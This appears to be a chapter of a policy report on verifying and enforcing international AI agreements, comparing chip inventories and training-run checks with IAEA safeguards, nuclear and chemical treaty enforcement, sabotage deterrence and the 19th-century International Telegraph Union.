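Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips, and inspectors want to know whether 1,000 of them have gone missing. They do not have to check all 100,000. The IAEA (2022) uses this formula to decide how many items to verify:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)).

Here *N* is the number of declared items, *d* is the number missing, and *b* is the chance the inspectors will accept of not noticing. If they check *n* chips at random, any particular missing chip stays out of their sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *d* missing chips stay out with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula. With *b* at 5%, it comes to

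100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 299.1,

so inspectors would check 300 chips. The formula is an approximation, but a good one. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation never saves more than three checks in the cases that matter for safeguards.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of missing chips. The last column uses the same assumptions as the example training run (10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, at 40% of top speed).

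| Missing chips out of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time the missing chips would need for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 300 | 9½ months |
| 100 | 2,952 | 8 years |
| 10 | 25,887 | 79 years |

The most dangerous diversions are therefore the easiest to detect. The size of the stock hardly affects the number of checks needed if the missing share stays the same. If 10,000 of a million chips are missing, 300 checks are again enough.

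Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They can be counted exactly and can carry serial numbers, so there is no measurement error that could conceal a theft. But inspectors would need a reliable way to tell a genuine chip from a dummy. If their test detected only 80% of dummies, they would have to make about 374 checks instead of 300. Inspectors, not the host, would also have to choose which chips to check, and they would have to prevent the host from showing them the same chips at two sites.

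A clean result would mean that the declared chips were very probably there, give or take a few hundred. It would not show what they were computing or rule out undeclared chips, the equivalent of Iraq's undeclared nuclear work.

Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the country's declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods of detecting illicit training runs and data centres into three groups. The first, which includes satellite pictures, customs data and whistleblowers, needs little or no cooperation from the suspected country. The second consists of inspections, which need the country's consent, and the third depends on features of the chips themselves. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would draw roughly 15 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. Many factories use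 that much, so a site's power bill would give inspectors a reason to look but would not prove that it held AI chips.

### Which IAEA tools carry over to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which of the IAEA's tools would be useful for AI, leaving aside whether AI needs a similar agency. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. They fall into three streams of information: what the state reports, what the IAEA collects through its own activities, and what it gets from elsewhere, such as published sources. For each tool, she looks for an AI counterpart, both for model development and for compute.

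She judges every tool on four kinds of feasibility: technical (how complex it would be to build), institutional (whether it needs several countries to cooperate), political (who would be willing and able to use it), and temporal (whether it would take about a year or much longer). She discusses three of the tools in detail and gives each an overall rating.

She rates only one high, a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then correct the labels, which takes each of them five minutes to an hour a day. An AI version could follow model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission, and some of this work already exists, such as Epoch AI's estimates of the size of individual data centres.

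Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance by reporting trade monthly instead of yearly. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Krawec would like them to add incidents, misuse and the results of adversarial tests. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not replace external checks.

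Krawec gives her low rating to the inventory list, in which a facility itemises all its nuclear material. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the chips, servers and networking equipment in each data centre. This isn't technically difficult, but she rates it low because it needs an international body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they show a trade-off that is hard to avoid. A tool that requires nothing from developers is easy to introduce, but for the same reason it would reveal little that they wanted to hide. The inventory list is the hardest of the three to introduce, and it is the only one that would make the 300-chip sample possible. Public databases are still worth building now, but the IAEA uses them mainly to test declarations, and no such declarations exist for AI.

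### Checking what the chips compute

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) covers checks that Washington and Beijing might both accept. The twelve researchers, from China, the United States and other countries, first turn broad goals into concrete claims that could be checked. They then discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

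The claims being checked have to be quite specific. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples, such as that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed an agreed safety test, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in governments wanting them. But it makes the useful point that some tools can check only one kind of claim. Engineers therefore need to know fairly early which rules governments are likely to choose.

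Oversight by people such as auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers is probably the most mature way to check compliance. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with site visits and interviews. However, the British and American officials who test frontier models see what a company chooses to show them, and neither country has let a rival's inspectors into its AI laboratories.

Proof-based checks would rely on evidence that a developer could not easily fake. In a scheme Yonadav Shavit worked out in 2023, chips would store occasional fingerprints of the weights during training. The developer would keep a full record of the run, and an inspector would repeat the computation for randomly chosen segments and compare the results with the fingerprints. If the record has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them, the same sampling formula gives a 95% chance of catching at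 least one by repeating 296.

Those 296 segments are about 3% of the run. For the example run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, repeating them would occupy 10,000 chips for nearly four weeks. The inspectors would need a large computer that both governments trusted, and they would hold the developer's weights and data while using it. Two honest runs can also differ slightly because chips may add numbers in a different order, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches without letting developers use them to hide cheating. The method is well understood in theory but far from ready for routine inspections of frontier models.

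The infrastructure approach checks compliance through chips and data centres. The location checks that Avellar and Grunewald examined are fairly close to use, but chips that report reliably on their computations without leaking the contents are much further off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these technologies.

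Several weak layers can make a strong system. If each of the six had only a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it once in 64 times. But a government that controlled the site, the staff and the monitoring equipment might defeat several layers at once, so inspectors would want at least one that the host could not interfere with, such as satellites or foreign intelligence.

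An agreement can also end up limiting whatever is easiest to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* analyses limits on training compute partly because they are easier to verify. A rule requiring developers to first show that a model is safe might be better, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say how anyone would verify compliance. With a compute limit, inspectors could confirm that every developer had complied even if one of them had trained a dangerous model.

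These measures require both the American and Chinese governments to be willing. After the summit in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue with the United States on AI, but the United States government had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. Chinese and American researchers were involved in the November paper, which shows that experts on both sides can discuss verification in detail but does not commit either government to anything.

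### Could AI verification become manageable?

Baker makes the most careful case that verification could work for AI. He compares the likely obstacles with those in nuclear arms control, and calls an obstacle manageable if governments adopted a nuclear verification system that faced one at least as bad and the system worked. He considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips with built-in verification features.

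The nuclear record is fairly reassuring on this narrower question. Developers may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of AI inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than the price of one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Governments may lack the necessary laws and experience, but every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

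Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them, and on governments setting up an initial, incomplete system that they can expand quickly when they see the need. He adds that states will probably tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least until they take the danger as seriously.

The first of these conditions matters most, and secrecy is where the nuclear comparison is weakest. Measuring a missile does not give an inspector the missile, but an inspector who can read a model's weights could copy the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main difficulties, along with the burden of proving a negative. Inspection devices could in theory report only whether a developer had followed the rule, but then both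 countries would have to trust the devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials would presumably be at least as suspicious of an American chip openly designed to report on its user.

If Chinese and American engineers designed a device together, published the design, and let each side pick random units to take apart, neither side would have to trust the other's manufacturer. Nuclear inspectors and their hosts already do something similar when they check each other's equipment. Joint development would be slow and would have to start well before there was a treaty.

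Software creates a different problem. Better training methods can make a compute threshold obsolete, but inspectors cannot see those methods, so they might accurately verify compliance with an outdated rule. Baker's argument therefore better supports the claim that states can check limits on hardware than the claim that they can check whether AI development is safe. He also notes that his approach works only if nobody can evade the rules by using ordinary chips, which the rules would not cover.

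Many of the plants that the IAEA and the OPCW inspect belong to companies, so private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspections than people sometimes suggest. Nuclear-weapon states with commercial nuclear plants volunteered to accept safeguards on them, to ease fears that inspections would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. But governments have kept exceptions. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry, and lets the president deny an inspection on national security grounds. A president would be tempted to use such a power to block inspection of a data centre that served the armed forces, and the largest AI companies now do military work.

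A data centre also holds the information of many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The safest solution would be to keep large training clusters in separate buildings, as India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones. This would give inspectors a much smaller place to watch, but companies would lose some flexibility, since they like to move chips between training and serving customers as demand changes.

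Baker's advice to start small and expand later has worked for nuclear weapons, but largely because the failures left time to recover. Iraq came close to a bomb under the weak early system, but a war interrupted its programme, and the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol six years later. With AI, a hidden cluster could finish a large training run within a month, and the developer could copy the weights the same day. A system for AI could reasonably begin with few inspectors and simple methods, but it would need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, because states may be slow to accept it later. In mid-2025, about a quarter of the states with nuclear safeguards agreements still had no Additional Protocol in force.

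## What happens when a state breaks the rules or leaves

Inspectors can report a violation, but they rely on other governments to punish it. The nuclear regime has a written procedure for acting on these reports, but it works slowly, as Iran's case showed again in 2026.

### From a finding to a penalty

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), by a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, divides the agency's part of the procedure into five steps. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance and, if so, calls on it to remedy the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

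The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report a state once it has found non-compliance. Standard safeguards agreements also let the Board report a state without proof of a bomb, when the agency cannot rule out that some nuclear material has gone into weapons, so a government cannot protect itself by locking inspectors out. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because inspectors turned away from a data centre could hardly prove what was running inside.

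The procedure can stall at the Board. In 2004 and 2005 the director general reported that South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and activities, including South Korean experiments with enrichment and plutonium. The Board never formally found either country in non-compliance and closed both cases with a chairman's summary. Goldschmidt thinks both were effectively cases of non-compliance and that politics partly explains the leniency towards South Korea. South Korea had, however, come forward voluntarily.

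The statute also sets no deadline for reporting. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report it until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. It put off the report three times in between, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

The Security Council can then impose binding sanctions or authorise force. This takes nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the permanent members, the same five countries the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Every government must then apply any sanctions at home.

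The Board can also use a report to reward a state for admitting a violation. After Libya gave up its secret weapons programme, the Board reported the case to the Council in 2004 "for information purposes only". The Council welcomed Libya's cooperation, and the United States began lifting its own sanctions.

### Iran since 2003

By late 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities. Its Board delayed a finding of noncompliance because Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment. The Board made the finding in September 2005 and reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Russia and China voted for the sanctions.

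Those sanctions, along with harsher American and European ones, helped produce the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and extra inspections in return for sanctions relief. This is the best evidence that the full procedure can work. But the United States left the deal in 2018, when, as Wasil and colleagues note, IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits.

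The negotiators of the 2015 deal got around the veto with a procedure called "snapback". If a party told the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a veto could only block that vote, it could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

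Russia and China reject the restored sanctions as illegal, and snapback gave them no reason to help enforce them. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that a year later the committee overseeing the sanctions had still not met. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts meant to monitor violations. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) adds that they had earlier rejected all eight candidates for the panel. The sanctions remain formally binding, and governments that want to enforce them can.

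Israel and the United States also used force without the Council's approval. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. But inspectors have not returned to them, so they cannot say what happened to the 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten weapons. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of it is still at one site.

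The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not rule out diversion, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* noted that inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency must first condemn the attacks. Washington and Tehran had already missed their own 17 August deadline for a nuclear agreement.

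### North Korea and the right to leave

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors' measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. The IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance in April. The UN Security Council only asked it to reconsider, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

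A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, but the agreement collapsed in late 2002 over American accusations of secret enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the Board's finding. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored the sanctions.

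A state can therefore build up nuclear technology as a member and leave when it is ready to use it for weapons. Goldschmidt wants the Council to decide in advance that withdrawal after a finding of non-compliance is a threat to peace, and that the departing state must surrender the nuclear material and equipment it obtained under safeguards. The Council has not adopted this rule. Iranian lawmakers submitted bills to leave the NPT in the spring of 2026 and again after the September referral. Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Tehran, reported in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that the later bill still needed the Speaker's approval before a debate.

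An AI treaty that supplied chips to its members would have the same weakness. A country that decided to leave would have little reason to return the chips, and its engineers would keep what they had learned.

### Syria and the Soviet Union

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Foreign ships removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared, but Syrian forces kept using chlorine and sarin. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

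The OPCW's members found a partial way around this. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, and no state could veto it. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia still blocked anything stronger at the Security Council, as Wasil notes. American missile strikes in 2017, and a joint strike with Britain and France in 2018, did not end Syria's chemical weapons programme either. Inspectors got a cooperative government only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

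The Soviet Union faced even milder consequences for its secret biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. After a senior scientist defected in 1989, Britain and the United States mostly pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, since they wanted his cooperation on larger matters. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, but the mutual visits he agreed to lapsed within a few years. No member of the Biological Weapons Convention took a complaint to the Security Council, as the treaty allows, and the Soviet Union would have had a veto there.

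### How the missile treaties ended

The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow had no outside enforcer. Each side's remedy for a violation was to stop complying itself.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, and in August 2019 it withdrew. Russia denied that its new missile had a banned range. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build missiles that the United States could not. Withdrawal was the only available penalty, and it came five years after the accusation and freed both sides to deploy the banned missiles.

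New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, broke down over Ukraine rather than over warheads. The parties paused inspections during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June. Both governments said they would keep to the limits anyway. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be just as vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan.

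### Did the NPT keep the number of nuclear states down?

Despite these failures, fewer states have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. More than 60 years later there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea is the only country that has left it. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had drawn safeguards conclusions for 179 states in its latest year of inspections, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Between 1991 and 2011 the agency's Board found only six states in non-compliance.

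It is much harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so his figure was partly a warning. States that did not want a bomb had the least reason to stay out of the treaty, which would make members look restrained even if the treaty had no effect. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But no statistical correction can fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the American alliances and pressure that came with it.

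The NPT probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, mainly by reassuring states that had only a moderate interest in the bomb. It was much less effective at restraining governments that badly wanted it.

### What it takes to deter cheating

Like the two rivals in the restraint problem, a government complies if the chance of detection (*p*) times the cost of being caught (*c*) exceeds its gain from cheating (*g*):

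*p* × *c* > *g*.

If a state gains 10 by breaking the rules and loses 30 if caught, the chance of detection must be greater than one in three to deter it. For most members of the NPT, the gain from cheating (*g*) was small, so even modest inspections and uncertain penalties were enough to deter them.

The formula assumes that a state caught cheating is always punished. If the penalty depends on a vote that fails half the time, the expected penalty falls to 15, and the chance of detection must exceed two in three for compliance to be the better choice. The formula also assumes that the state keeps its gain even when caught. If others detect the cheating early enough to stop it, the state gains 10 only when it goes undetected. Compliance is then better if *p* × 30 exceeds (1 − *p*) × 10, which requires a chance of detection above one in four.

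A lead in AI, however, could make penalties a weaker deterrent. A state that finished a very powerful model before any penalty arrived might be able to ignore the penalty, perhaps because it no longer needed foreign suppliers or because other governments were afraid to confront it. If the chance that it could ignore the penalty is *e*, the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × (1 − *e*) × *c* > *g*.

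| When the penalty arrives | Chance of detection needed (gain 10, cost 30) |
|---|---|
| In time to stop the cheat from gaining anything | Above 25% |
| After the gain, at full cost | Above 33% |
| After the gain, with a 50% chance that the lead cancels it | Above 67% |
| After the gain, with a 75% chance that the lead cancels it | Even certain detection is not enough |

Making a penalty harsher is a poor way to make up for its being late. If the lead had a 90% chance of cancelling the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed 100 even with perfect detection. These numbers are only illustrative, and a government that doubted it could control the model would expect to gain much less. But the designers of an AI treaty should probably care more about making penalties quick than making them severe.

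### The veto and the calendar

The UN Charter obliges Security Council members to abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States or China could therefore veto a penalty against itself. Baruch tried to solve this problem in 1946 by proposing punishments that no state could veto.

The Council could still be useful against a third country that Washington and Beijing both wanted to stop, as it was against Iran in 2006. Even then it might be too slow. The example training run on 100,000 chips took 90 days. A violator could have completed five such runs between the Board's finding on Iran in June 2025 and the Board's report to the Council.

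Some of the delay is avoidable. Governments could agree in advance what happens if a state refuses an inspection, and the treaty's members could find a violation by majority vote, as the OPCW's members did with Syria. Snapback could also work better in a bilateral deal than it did at the UN. The United States could suspend some chip controls, and China some of its controls on rare earths, on the understanding that either could restore its own within days without going through a committee. But either government could also do so on a pretext, and the other would have no neutral body to appeal to.

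### Taking away the chips

Cutting off chips is the most obvious penalty for a state that trains a forbidden model, because so few companies can supply them. It would also be fairly quick, since American officials can halt exports or revoke a licence for rented computing in a day.

Cutting off a state's chip supply mostly affects its future training. A violator that already had 100,000 chips could finish a training run before it missed the next delivery. China has already lost access to most advanced American chips, so the threat has little force against it unless the United States first restores some access. The penalty is also lopsided. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying the United States, but it is hard to imagine them doing so because all three depend on American protection or technology.

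Muhammad Amir, writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, doubts that chips give anyone enough leverage. He notes that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. That shows China could adapt, although making a phone chip falls far short of building a cluster that can train a frontier model. Amir would replace enforced pauses with restraints that each side already has reason to observe, such as crisis hotlines and human control over lethal force. Hotlines fit that description well, but human control may not, because a military that feared losing to a faster automated opponent would be tempted to drop it.

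A cut-off could hurt a violator sooner if chips were designed to stop working unless someone renewed their licence every few weeks, because it would then affect chips the violator already had. But whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres at will, and neither the United States nor China would readily give the other that power.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a deterrent that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively pursues dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies or, at the extreme,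 bomb data centres. The three think the leading powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear and to build data centres far from cities.

The attraction is timing. Sabotage would strike before the gain, which is the top row of the table, and no veto could stop it.

A saboteur would have to know when to act, though. Mutual assured destruction deters the use of weapons, and a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. A bid for AI dominance could look much like an ordinary commercial training run, and outsiders might not see a decisive improvement in methods. If a government waited for certainty, it could be too late to stop the bid, but acting on suspicion could start a conflict over an ordinary commercial system.

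Attacks on nuclear programmes also have a discouraging record. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more running than before. Such attacks can still delay a programme, and a few months might matter in a close race. But bombing did not establish where Iran's uranium was, and an AI developer could restart a damaged training run from a saved copy of the weights if it had enough chips left.

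All these targets belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before it had a bomb, and decided against it. The United States and China could now each respond to an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb those data centres is hard to believe. Threats of cyberattack are more credible, but a developer can do more to defend against them.

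The threat of sabotage would also undermine inspections. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran argues demands for access during the war are an attempt to gather intelligence for further strikes. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing information about its facilities to Israel and the United States. Whether or not that is true, a government that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its data centres, because the declarations that would let inspectors count its chips would also show a rival where to strike.

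## How the telegraph union got states to adopt common technical rules

Members of the International Telegraph Union mostly followed its technical rules, even though it had no power to punish anyone, because a telegraph line across a border is useful only if the operators at both ends work the same way. They also promised to send one another a map of their lines every year, but the union had no inspectors to check the maps.

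### A telegram before 1865

In 1852 France and the German state of Baden opened a shared telegraph office in Strasbourg, with one clerk from each country. The French clerk wrote out a message from Paris on a form and handed it to his colleague, who translated it into German and sent it on, according to ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*. Messages between Berlin and Vienna passed through a similar office, where Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates.

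Each connection also needed its own agreement. Prussia's territory was scattered, so it needed 15 conventions with other German states just to link Berlin to Prussia's borders, according to ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015).

Sending a telegram from Britain to the continent was harder still. According to Richardson's *The cost of a telegram* (2015), the sender had to choose a British company, a cable company to cross the Channel, a route through Europe and a method of delivery at the far end. Each network set its own limits on length, and some also restricted the language, so the message had to meet the strictest rules along the route. Operators who did not know the language often garbled the text. If the message never arrived, the sender could recover only the fee.

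Two regional unions removed some of these obstacles. Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony founded one in 1850, and France, Belgium, Sardinia, Spain and Switzerland founded the other in 1855. Both charged by distance, but the German-speaking union divided its international revenue according to the length of each state's lines, while the western union divided it according to how far messages travelled through each state. A small country with 5% of the lines and 20% of the traffic would have received 5% of the revenue under the first system and about 20% under the second. Further agreements connected the two unions, and by the early 1860s a single telegram could fall under three slightly different conventions, depending on its route.

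### What 20 states agreed in Paris

Delegates from 20 states met in Paris on 1 March 1865. Telegraph officials did most of the drafting, in 16 meetings, and diplomats signed the resulting convention on 17 May. ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)* reproduces all of the convention's 63 articles.

The convention adopted the Morse apparatus for international lines, though only "provisionally", and did not regulate domestic lines. It recognised everyone's right to send international telegrams. Governments promised to keep messages secret and deliver them properly, but accepted no liability if they failed.

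Prices became much simpler. All telegrams sent between the same two countries by the same route had the same basic price, although a very large country could be split into two zones. The basic price covered 20 words, and each additional group of up to ten words added half that price. If 20 words cost 4 francs, a 45-word telegram cost 10 francs.

The office that accepted a telegram usually collected the whole price, and each state along the route then kept its share and credited the rest to the next state. Suppose a telegram from Paris to Vienna through Switzerland cost 6 francs, of which France was due 2, Switzerland 1 and Austria 3. France kept 2 francs and credited Switzerland with 4. Switzerland kept 1 and credited Austria with 3. Neighbouring states settled their accounts every month and paid the balance every quarter.

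Governments kept a great deal of power. They could stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state or contrary to law, public order or morals, as long as they told the sender at once. They could suspend international service for as long as they liked if they notified the other members. They could refuse private messages in code, except those passing through their territory to another country. They could also leave the union on a year's notice.

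Governments used these reservations during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, when France, Belgium and four German members suspended some or all of their service. But the reservations also made the convention much easier to sign, since a government could accept common equipment and prices without giving up control over what people said. Tworek and Müller, in *Introduction*, see the same pattern in later communications technologies, where states have succeeded in coordinating technical standards far more often than in regulating content.

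### The office in Bern

France also wanted a permanent commission with a delegate from every member, but the Paris conference rejected the idea. Louis Curchod, who ran the Swiss telegraphs, thought such a commission would take too long to assemble and decide anything. At the next conference, in Vienna in 1868, he proposed a small office under an experienced telegraph official to deal with everyday problems as they came up. The delegates agreed, put the office in Bern under the Swiss government and asked for Curchod to run it.

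The union's office collected information, drew up tables of prices and statistics, and published a journal. Balbi, Fari and colleagues point out in *Swiss Specialties. Switzerland's Role in the Genesis of the Telegraph Union, 1855-1875* that Switzerland controlled the office's budget and staff. Germany tried in 1871 to make the office answer only to the members' conference, but its heads remained Swiss until the Second World War.

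A report by the Bureau international des Administrations télégraphiques, as the office was called, shows that it handled disputes between 1869 and 1871 by writing letters. When a cable company offered newspapers a discount, the bureau told the company that this seemed to break the rule on uniform prices and left the offer out of its official notices. The company disagreed and no government objected, but the company later withdrew the discount. When France wanted to complain about the price of telegrams to Bombay, the bureau advised against it, and France dropped the matter until the next conference.

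An office that could only write letters could handle disputes like these because they concerned small sums and unclear wording, and nobody had much reason to hide the facts.

### Why the technical rules enforced themselves

An operator who used the wrong code on an international line would get no sensible reply, so both ends would notice the mistake within minutes. Cheating on the accounts was harder to spot, but the neighbouring state had its own records of the same telegrams. A government that broke these rules openly would mainly have hurt its own merchants, newspapers and diplomats.

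This is the coordination problem from the first payoff table, extended to many states. Suppose each state gains *v* from being able to exchange messages with one other member, and following the common rules costs it *s*. In a union of *n* members, a state that leaves loses *v*(*n* − 1) and saves *s*. It therefore stays if

*v*(*n* − 1) > *s*.

If *v* is 1 and *s* is 5, a union of four will not hold together, because a member that leaves loses only 3, which is less than *s*. In a union of 20, it would lose 19. Each new member increases what all the others would lose by leaving, which is part of what Tworek and Müller mean by the "network power" of a successful standard.

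The formula also shows why the regional unions were so important. A standard with few users attracts few new ones, so someone has to get it started. By 1865 most of the delegates' governments were already following very similar rules, and only 11 of the convention's 63 articles were new. *Bringing together the two large electric currents that divide Europe* (Balbi, Calvo and colleagues) describes how the western union deliberately copied existing agreements. Its founders even discussed keeping the same article numbers. France had also replaced its own telegraph equipment with Morse a decade before the Paris conference.

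Before the convention, states had built incompatible systems and then spent some 16 years bringing them together. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) attributes the convention's success to good timing, because states agreed before incompatible systems became entrenched, but this explanation is a little too simple given that history. The more useful lesson for AI may be that small groups can begin separately, provided they keep copying one another's rules.

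Unlike some of the convention's other rules, the promise of secrecy did not enforce itself. It depended on trust, because a government that secretly read the telegrams passing through its offices lost no traffic unless someone found out. Faveri and colleagues give the example of the Zimmermann telegram, a German diplomatic message that Britain intercepted in 1917 on a route it controlled, after cutting Germany's undersea cables during the First World War. Enemies at war could hardly expect privacy from each other, but reading a message did not require breaking any technical standard, and working lines made it easier.

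### Britain, the United States and the undersea cables

Private companies ran Britain's telegraphs, so France did not invite Britain to the Paris conference. The members had state telegraph services, which could put an agreed price into effect directly. Britain nationalised its inland telegraphs in 1870 and represented itself from the Rome conference of 1871 onwards. American telegraphs stayed private. The United States sent observers without a vote and did not accept the international telegraph regulations until after the Second World War.

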